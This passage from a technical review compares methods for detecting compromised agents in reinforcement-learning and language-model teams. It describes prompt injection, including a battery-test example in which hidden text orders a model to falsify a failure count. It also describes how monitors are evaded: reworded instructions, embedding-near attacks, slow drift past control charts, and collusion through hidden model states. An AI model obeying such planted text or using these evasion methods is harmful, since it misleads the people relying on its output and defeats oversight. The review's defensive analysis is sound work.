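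False accusations are dangerous because the agent making them can otherwise behave normally. Under the one-alarm rule, a single compromised unit in MMM could have all nine teammates evicted while fighting just as the observers expect. Peer detectors score only actions, so a high AUC does not protect against this attack. Evicting members on one alarm may therefore let the adversary do more harm through false accusations than through the victim's actions.

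Observers could send their scores instead of votes, which would preserve more evidence when everyone is honest. But if the team adds up the scores, one dishonest observer can decide the outcome by reporting an enormous number. Voting or taking the median score limits each observer's influence.

### Getting everyone to count the same votes

The count of 2f + 1 depends on all agents seeing the same votes. They do if a trusted computer collects and publishes the votes. Without one, agents have to exchange messages, and a liar can send different messages to different teammates.

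Suppose a team of four evicts a member after two alarms. B has raised a false alarm about the healthy agent A, and C has not. The liar D tells B that it also accuses A, but tells C that it doesn't. B counts two alarms and stops cooperating with A, while C counts one and keeps cooperating. The team is now divided, although three of its four members are honest.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that honest participants can agree despite m traitors if and only if there are at least 3m + 1 participants in total. The result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one and that participants notice when a message is missing.

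For m = 1, A, B and C tell one another what D told them, and each accepts the majority of the three versions. They may not learn what D thinks, but they all record the same vote as D's. A team of three cannot do this. Tag has enough observers to outvote one compromised predator, but too few agents to agree on the votes using unsigned messages.

Digital signatures remove the 3m + 1 limit. If nobody can forge a signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, B can show C the accusation that D signed, and C can see that D contradicted itself. An adversary with full control of D can still sign lies in D's name. Signatures therefore help the team agree on what D said but not on whether it was true, and the rule for counting votes must still tolerate D's false accusation.

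Research on teams of trained agents usually uses "Byzantine" more narrowly. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses it for agents that take arbitrary worst-case actions because of a fault or an attack. A team that is robust to such actions may still be vulnerable to contradictory messages.

### A test with two victims

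Kazari and colleagues tested the Gaussian detector on two victims at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted a detection only when the observers had found both. The results, with the earlier ones for a single victim, were:

| Game | Attack | Team reward, one victim | Team reward, two victims | AUC, one victim | AUC, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Action | −107.6 | −109.6 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
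| Multiwalker | Random | −75.6 | −96.0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Pistonball | Action | 83.1 | 75.8 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pistonball | Random | 202.1 | 180.6 | 0.997 | 0.983 |

Adding a second victim barely increased the damage from the action attack, presumably because one trained adversary had already ruined most of the task. By contrast, two randomly moving pistons did nearly twice as much damage as one.

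The AUC in Multiwalker did not fall, which is surprising because finding two victims should be harder than finding one. If the same rule applied to unattacked episodes, a false positive would have required false alarms about both agents, which happens less often. The stricter rule could then have raised the AUC even if the observers were no better.

The test shows that the detector can identify more than one misbehaving agent, but not whether it still works when agents send false reports. The paper's adversary changes the victims' actions but sends no false reports. The test also counts only alarms from agents other than the victims, although a deployed team would not know in advance whose alarms to ignore.

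### Comparing all agents in one place

Some systems have a central computer that can collect data from every agent. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, uses such data to find compromised traffic lights in simulated grids of 25 and 100 intersections. Each light is an agent that learned which neighbours to listen to, using a communication method called BayesG. After a run, BARD-MARL ranks the agents by suspicion:

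1. It groups the observations of all agents into eight typical traffic situations.
2. For each agent, it draws a graph of how the agent moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one setting produces a small, simple graph.
3. It measures how far the agent's probabilities of listening to its neighbours depart from a default of 20%.
4. It applies an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats agents that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalous.

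One version, V1, averages two suspicion scores, one from the graphs and one from the communication data. The other, V2, gives all the features to a single Isolation Forest. Both look for agents that differ from the others, so they don't require a prediction of what each agent should do, but they do rely on most agents being healthy and fairly similar.

Murimi tested four attacks. One inverted the reported queues, one added random noise to the observations, one fixed each victim on a single traffic phase, and one made all victims favour the same phase. The table gives the AUC averaged over tests in which 10%, 20% and 30% of the agents were compromised. The z-score baseline flags unusual observations.

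| Attack | V1, 25 agents | V2, 25 agents | Z-score, 25 agents | V1, 100 agents | V2, 100 agents | Z-score, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted observations | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.388 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Random noise | 0.530 | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.411 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Fixed action | 0.364 | 0.592 | 0.337 | 0.742 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordinated | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.380 | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
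| Average | 0.510 | 0.581 | 0.462 | 0.566 | 0.727 | 0.663 |

V2 worked well only against the two attacks on actions in the larger grid. On the smaller grid, its average was not far above guessing. On the larger grid, the z-score did better than V2 against both attacks on observations.

The communication data contributed little. Without them, the average AUC was 0.579 on the small grid (25 agents) and 0.701 on the large one (100 agents), close to V2's results. When the detector used only communication data against inverted observations, its AUC was 0.719 on the small grid and 0.331 on the large one. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank victims as more trustworthy than healthy agents. Reversing the ranking would correct this on the large grid but make the detector worse than chance on the small one.

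The best individual results were much higher, and all came from tests with 10% of the agents compromised. On the large grid, V2 reached 0.982 against both the fixed-action and coordinated attacks. On the small grid, V1 reached 0.843 against inverted observations, and the policy graphs alone reached 0.917 against the coordinated attack.

That last result did not hold when the adversary controlled more agents. The average over all three shares was 0.602, so the average for 20% and 30% must have been about 0.44, which is worse than guessing. This kind of comparison can therefore fail even when the adversary controls only a minority of agents, probably because a large group of victims all doing the same thing no longer looks unusual.

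Even an AUC of 0.982 leads to many false positives. Murimi's tests gave the detector the true share of compromised agents, and it flagged exactly that share. Its best F1 score on the large grid was 0.78, so about eight of every ten flagged lights were compromised and two were healthy. An operator who assumes a share of 10% when no lights are compromised would flag ten healthy lights. Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work.

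A central detector also depends on accurate records. None of the four attacks makes a victim send the detector a false history of its observations and actions. An adversary with full control of a traffic light could do this, and the detector would then compare the healthy agents' histories with a false one.

### What detection buys

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links to lights the detector flagged. This helped in some conditions but did not meet the preset success criteria across all of them, and in one test with random noise it did statistically significant harm. The detector was close to guessing against noise, so it probably cut off many healthy lights. Cutting the links also leaves a compromised light in control of its own intersection.

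The other evidence on response is Dán's slide, on which detection and response won 36% of games. The slide does not name the game, but it is very probably the StarCraft battle 2s3z, with an adversary controlling one unit to minimise the team's reward. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) reports win rates in that setting for the slide's other five methods, and they match the slide exactly. Apart from the oracle, the best of those five was EIR-MAPPO, the robust-training method by Li, Guo and colleagues, with 35%. The paper does not include detection and response, so it remains unclear which detector the team on the slide used and what the team did after an alarm.

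The one-point lead over EIR-MAPPO means little. If each of the five units served as the victim in 50 games, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The comparison with the undefended team, which won no games, is more informative.

The 2023 detector had an AUC of 1 against this type of attack in 2s3z. If the responding team used that detector, finding the victim was probably not its main difficulty. The team had lost one of its five units in a battle between equal forces, and the other four needed a good way to fight without it. The oracle, which was told the type of adversary and had trained against it, still lost a quarter of its games.

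Kazari and Dán also propose a new training method, BATPAL, which was not on the slide and won 72% of these games. It works as follows:

1. Measure an attack's severity as the loss it causes an ordinary team, divided by the largest loss that an attack on the same victim could cause.
2. Divide the range of severity into four levels and train an adversary for each level.
3. Train the team against these adversaries, and also without any adversary.
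4. Give each agent a network that estimates, from the agent's own history, which teammate is compromised and how severe the attack is. The agent's policy uses this estimate to choose actions.

BATPAL thus includes a form of detection, but it does not raise an alarm or remove agents from the team. Each agent adjusts its behaviour gradually as its estimate changes, so the team need not lose a healthy member over a mistaken suspicion. Without the estimates, the win rate in the same test was 33%. The full method won 98% of unattacked games, so the added caution barely reduced performance when there was no attack.

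The result is sensitive to the number of severity levels. Against the same attack, the win rate was 16% with three levels instead of four, and 79% with five. The 79% is above the oracle's 75%, so the oracle is not a true upper limit.

In a November 2025 seminar abstract, Dán argued that systems in safety-critical settings must be robust to attacks and must also detect and respond to them. The StarCraft results support combining the two more than they support a separate detector followed by a response. But they concern the attack that is easiest for peer detectors to catch, and they measure only games won, not whether anyone identified the victim.

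With more victims, the team's ability to respond to the attack becomes a tighter limit than its ability to identify the compromised units. In MMM, BATPAL won 89% of games against the action attack on one unit. A version trained for up to three victims won 32% with two. With three, that version and the two competing methods in that test won no games. By the counting argument above, nine perfect observers could still identify up to four compromised units in that battle, even if those units lied.

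## Teams of language-model agents

Developers now also build teams of agents that run on large language models. Each agent is a program that sends a model a text, called the context, and acts on the reply. The context holds the agent's instructions, the task, messages from teammates, stored memories and the results of tool calls, such as web searches. The reply can contain messages to teammates and further tool calls. In the terms used so far, the context is what the agent observes, and the agent's messages and tool calls are its actions.

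### Hostile instructions and self-checks

Lin and colleagues needed access to the StarCraft unit's network to falsify its observations. A plain sentence may be enough against a language model, because its context mixes data with instructions and the model can treat data as instructions. The adversary can hide the sentence in a web page, a stored memory or a teammate's message. According to *ChannelGuard* (2026), Qwen and Llama, which had no provider's filter, followed 80% and 77% of the malicious instructions in user prompts, respectively.

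In an observation attack, the model itself writes the harmful message or tool call. Under action control, the adversary replaces the agent's output, for example by altering messages in transit or running another program under the agent's name.

One simple safeguard is a self-check, in which the agent prompts the same model to judge whether the planned reply serves the task. If the check uses the same context, its input includes the hostile instruction, which may order the model to approve the reply. A false sensor reading can fool a robot's detector only by looking normal, but a hostile instruction can also dictate the detector's answer.

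A check that doesn't use a language model avoids this problem. *ChannelGuard* searches text for suspicious phrases before the agent receives it. It cut the two rates above to 3% and 10%, and it stopped all 30 attacks hidden in tool outputs on each of five models. With only 30 attacks per model, the true failure rate on any one model could still be nearly 10%. Attackers could also get past the check by rewording the instruction.

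An adversary that controls an agent's actions may leave no trace in the agent's context, so rereading the context may not reveal the attack. If the adversary alters messages in transit, the agent can compare what it wrote with what its teammates received, much as a robot can compare its commands with its movements. This comparison fails if the adversary runs the agent itself.

### What peers can see

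Peers see the messages sent to them, the results of shared tools and changes to shared files. They usually don't see the victim's context, memory or intermediate tool calls. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe an adversary who steers an agent's choice of tools while its final answer stays harmless, so a guard that reads only the answer finds nothing. Their list of threats, drafted with generative AI and reviewed by an expert, includes no measurements of how often this works.

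Agents may also communicate without text. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies bidders that collude in a simulated auction through their models' private internal states. A peer reading the transcript would miss this channel.

Even when peers can read every message, they may lack the means to judge it. Suppose a company rejects any batch of batteries in which more than 5% of the cells fail, and past batches had failure rates of 1% to 4%. The supplier sends an independent laboratory's report together with a cover letter. The report records 38 failures among 400 cells. The letter contains hidden text that orders any language model to report 8. Three agents process the documents:

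| Agent | Message | Check without the documents | Check against the laboratory report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 8 of 400 cells failed | A normal result | False: 38 failed |
| Analyst | The failure rate is 2%, below the limit | The arithmetic is right | The true rate is 9.5% |
| Writer | Accept the batch | Follows the company's rule | The company should reject it |

The analyst and the writer did their jobs correctly with the number they received. Neither can tell that the number is false, because nothing they see is related to the true number of failures. They are in the same position as the observer with zero correlation in the coin example.

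A peer that holds the laboratory report can catch the error at once. Whether it will do so depends on what else it reads and on how the adversary got in:

| Who checks the reader | Hidden instruction | Message altered in transit | Adversary runs the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader itself | Exposed to the same instruction | Can find the change if it sees the delivered message | The adversary decides the result |
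| A peer with only the messages | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| A peer with both documents | Can find the error, but is exposed to the instruction | Can find the error, but is exposed to the instruction | Can find the error, but is exposed to the instruction |
| A peer with only the laboratory report | Can find the error | Can find the error | Can find the error |

The best observer therefore has the source but not the hostile text. This isn't always possible, since the adversary may be able to hide the instruction in the source. The peer also has to repeat the reader's work. A peer that checks a random quarter of the documents misses a single falsified document 75% of the time, but it has a 94% chance of catching an adversary who falsifies ten.

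### Detectors that use the whole communication graph

Most recent detectors model the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and the channels between them as edges. They look for agents whose messages seem out of place, without looking up sources. Each message is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, check the team after each round of dialogue:

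1. Turn each agent's messages so far into an embedding for its node, and the messages between two agents into one for their edge.
2. Pass these through a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours.
3. Calculate the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. Cut the outgoing links of the agents that look compromised.

The detector is a network trained on conversations in which the attackers are labelled, all from teams running on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues tested it against three attacks: hostile prompts, hostile tool outputs and false memories. They measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. In a star-shaped team running on DeepSeek-V3, that share rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds of answering general-knowledge questions, but ended at 29% with the detector.

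The detector didn't always help. Against tool attacks on teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with the detector than without it in all four team layouts. In the star layout, for example, it was 25% instead of 17%. The detector may have cut off healthy agents whose messages differed from those in its training data.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector without labelled attacks. The detector combines the embedding of an agent's reply with the average embedding of its neighbours' replies and the average for the whole team. During training, it adds random noise to the embeddings of normal replies to imitate attackers, and learns to place normal agents close together and the imitations far away. In use, it treats the agents least similar to the rest of the team as the most suspicious.

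In the BlindGuard paper's tests, BlindGuard had an AUC of 0.60–0.94, compared with 0.94–1.00 for G-Safeguard, which is trained on labelled attacks. But when G-Safeguard was trained on hostile prompts and tested on false memories, its AUC fell to 0.60–0.64, while BlindGuard's was 0.73–0.79. In these tests, labelled training therefore improved detection of known attacks but did worse on new ones.

Miao and colleagues, like Murimi, had their detector flag exactly as many agents as there were attackers, in their case three. An operator would not know this number. Scoring agents by similarity also assumes that healthy agents write similar things, as they do when they debate the same question. This assumption might not hold for a team of specialists, such as a programmer and a lawyer.

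Several successors try to limit the damage from such mistakes. In the battery example, a detector that flags every agent repeating the false number would flag all three. *INFA-Guard* (2026) therefore distinguishes attackers from the agents they have infected, and *PropGuard* (2026) traces hostile content back through messages, memories and tool outputs to its source.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before the recipient acts on it. A graph network estimates how the message would affect all the agents over several rounds. A second network, trained on normal conversations, reconstructs the resulting states. A reconstruction error raises an alarm if it exceeds the median normal error by more than about 4.4 times the typical distance from that median, which corresponds to three standard deviations for a bell curve. In a team of eight, each message produces nine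 errors, one per agent and one for the whole team. If these were independent and followed a bell curve, about 1.2% of harmless messages would raise an alarm.

Shi and colleagues compared attack success rates in teams of eight agents with three attacks each. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XG-Guard, a graph detector that also examines individual words.

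| Defence | Hostile prompts | Tool attacks | False memories | Altered messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

SAIGuard has by far the lowest average, but about 80% of its lead over XG-Guard comes from its results against false memories. The two are almost equal against hostile prompts.

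After an alarm, SAIGuard blocks a hostile message from outside, or asks the sender of an altered message to write it again. Both responses keep every agent in the team. Asking for a new message works only if the adversary does not fully control the sender, because a fully controlled agent would send another false message.

### Does the graph help?

Guards such as Llama Guard check the inputs and outputs of one agent at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that such guards miss how hostile content spreads, but they didn't include one in their main experiments. The closest comparisons come from tests in which designers removed parts of their own detectors.

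Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard was much worse at detecting false-memory attacks when it used only the agent's own reply. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulated spread from SAIGuard, its F1 score on the same kind of attack fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. SAIGuard may depend less on the graph because it examines the incoming message directly, whereas BlindGuard has to infer the attack from what the agent wrote afterwards. Neither test shows how well a guard designed for single agents would have performed.

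Shi and colleagues also report a small experiment with six agents. After a tool attack, no agent's state deviated from normal by more than 3%, but the team's combined state deviated by 52%. They take this as evidence that an attack can look minor at each agent and still disrupt the team. The gap depends heavily on how they combined the agents' states. If they had joined the six states end to end into one long list of numbers, the team's deviation could not have exceeded the largest individual one. Averaging the states can produce a larger deviation, but a gap this wide requires the states to nearly cancel out.

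Embeddings reflect a message's topic and style, not whether it is true. A report of 8 failures probably has almost the same embedding as a report of 38. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a message scores below zero, normal messages score at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. Then any hostile message whose embedding is within γ/L of a normal message's embedding passes. Training on obvious attacks can make γ large, which lets hostile messages differ more from normal ones and still pass. One of their attacks puts a short hostile instruction inside a long, ordinary message, and another moves a little further from normal in each round.

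Other detectors read the agents' internal activations. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 score 0.22 higher than graph-based detectors on stealthy attacks when the agents worked synchronously. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model generally don't have.

Detection is also hard when there is no adversary. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 methods on ordinary errors by teams solving escape-room puzzles. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the language model. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the failures occurred in puzzles that the team solved anyway, so a monitor that checks only the final result would miss them.

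### Control charts for a group that keeps learning

The peer detectors by Kazari and colleagues rely on policies that stay fixed after deployment. Language-model agents with a memory keep changing, so a healthy agent may soon behave unlike its training data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, track such changes for the group as a whole:

1. At regular intervals, put the same questions to every agent and turn the answers into embeddings.
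2. Measure how much the answers differ between agents and between times, and place every agent at every time on a line that reflects these differences.
3. Compare the group's positions at different times, and summarise its state at each time as one number.
4. Raise an alarm if this number is more than k standard deviations from its mean over a reference period.

The last step is a Shewhart chart. It needs a reference period, which can be fixed at the start or move forward over time.

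The main simulation had 50 questions and five GPT-4o-mini agents, which learned by asking one another. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while the other ten changed from time to time. The chart raised repeated false alarms as the group learned if its reference period was fixed, but it rarely raised an alarm if the period covered the latest 200 steps.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent answer with a fixed false phrase up to 75% of the time. The moving chart clearly showed the change when the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, but raised few alarms when the agent took 800 steps. The other agents' accuracy also settled at a lower level after the slow attack than after the sudden one. Another study with 100 runs per condition also found slow attacks harder to detect, though it replaced the language model with a simple program to save money.

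A slow attack gets through because it becomes part of the reference. In an invented example, the group's number normally has a standard deviation of 1, the reference covers the last 200 steps and the alarm limit is three standard deviations. An adversary pushes the number up a little at every step. Ignoring sampling error in the limits, the chart behaves as follows:

| Push per step | Steps needed to move the group by 8 standard deviations | Alarms per 1,000 steps |
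|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7 |
| 0.002 | 4,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 7.0 |

In the slowest attack, the alarm rate is almost normal even though the group ends up far from where it began. A fixed chart would detect all three attacks, but it would also raise alarms if the group moved just as far because it learned something true.

CUSUM doesn't solve this if it also takes its reference from recent data, because an adversary can keep each deviation below the slack.

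Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a slow enough attack can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as the adversary likes. They assume that normal measurements are independent and identically distributed, but acknowledge that this was not true even in their simulations. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag honest learning or miss slow attacks, but prove this only for charts like theirs.

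An outside source of correct answers may ease the dilemma. In the simulation, the answers to 40 of the questions never changed, so an operator who knew them could test the agents on those questions without mistaking learning for an attack. An adversary could respond by lying only about the other ten questions, for which the operator would need up-to-date sources. The chart also doesn't identify the saboteur, so it can't replace a peer detector.

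### Observers that share a model

Agents that run on the same model may fail together, which would weaken the voting rules in the previous section. If they also read the same context with the model's randomness turned off, they give nearly the same answer.

How serious this is depends on how often the same instruction works on several observers at once, as well as on the overall success rate, such as the 80% for Qwen. Suppose five observers run on the same model and read the same hostile instruction. If each independently has an 80% chance of following it, at least one resists in 67% of cases and can raise the alarm. If instead 80% of instructions work on every copy of the model and the rest work on none, an observer resists in only 20% of cases. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to record which instructions succeed against several observers at once.

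The available measurements are indirect because they come from defences that train language-model agents to resist attacks, not from observers in a team. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines two such defences, which learned to react to different surface cues but failed in the same ways. In both, the true positive rate fell by 45 to 56 percentage points and the false positive rate was high. Using two differently trained checkers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

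The results from Ma and colleagues suggest that different models share some weaknesses but not others. DeepSeek-R1 picked out the right clue among distractions only 46% of the time, whereas the other four models managed at least 97%, so a second model would help with that task. But all five failed at 27% to 39% of tool calls. GPT-4.1 failed at 37% and GPT-5.4 at 33%. If they attempted the same calls and failed independently, both would fail at about 12% of them. If GPT-4.1 also failed at every call GPT-5.4 failed at, both would fail at 33%. The published averages don't show which figure is closer to the real overlap.

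Using different models in a team may also make monitoring harder. The monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* detected collusion with an average AUC of 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. A team might gain more from giving its observers different information, for example by showing one of them the laboratory report without the cover letter, because an observer that never reads a hostile instruction can't follow it.
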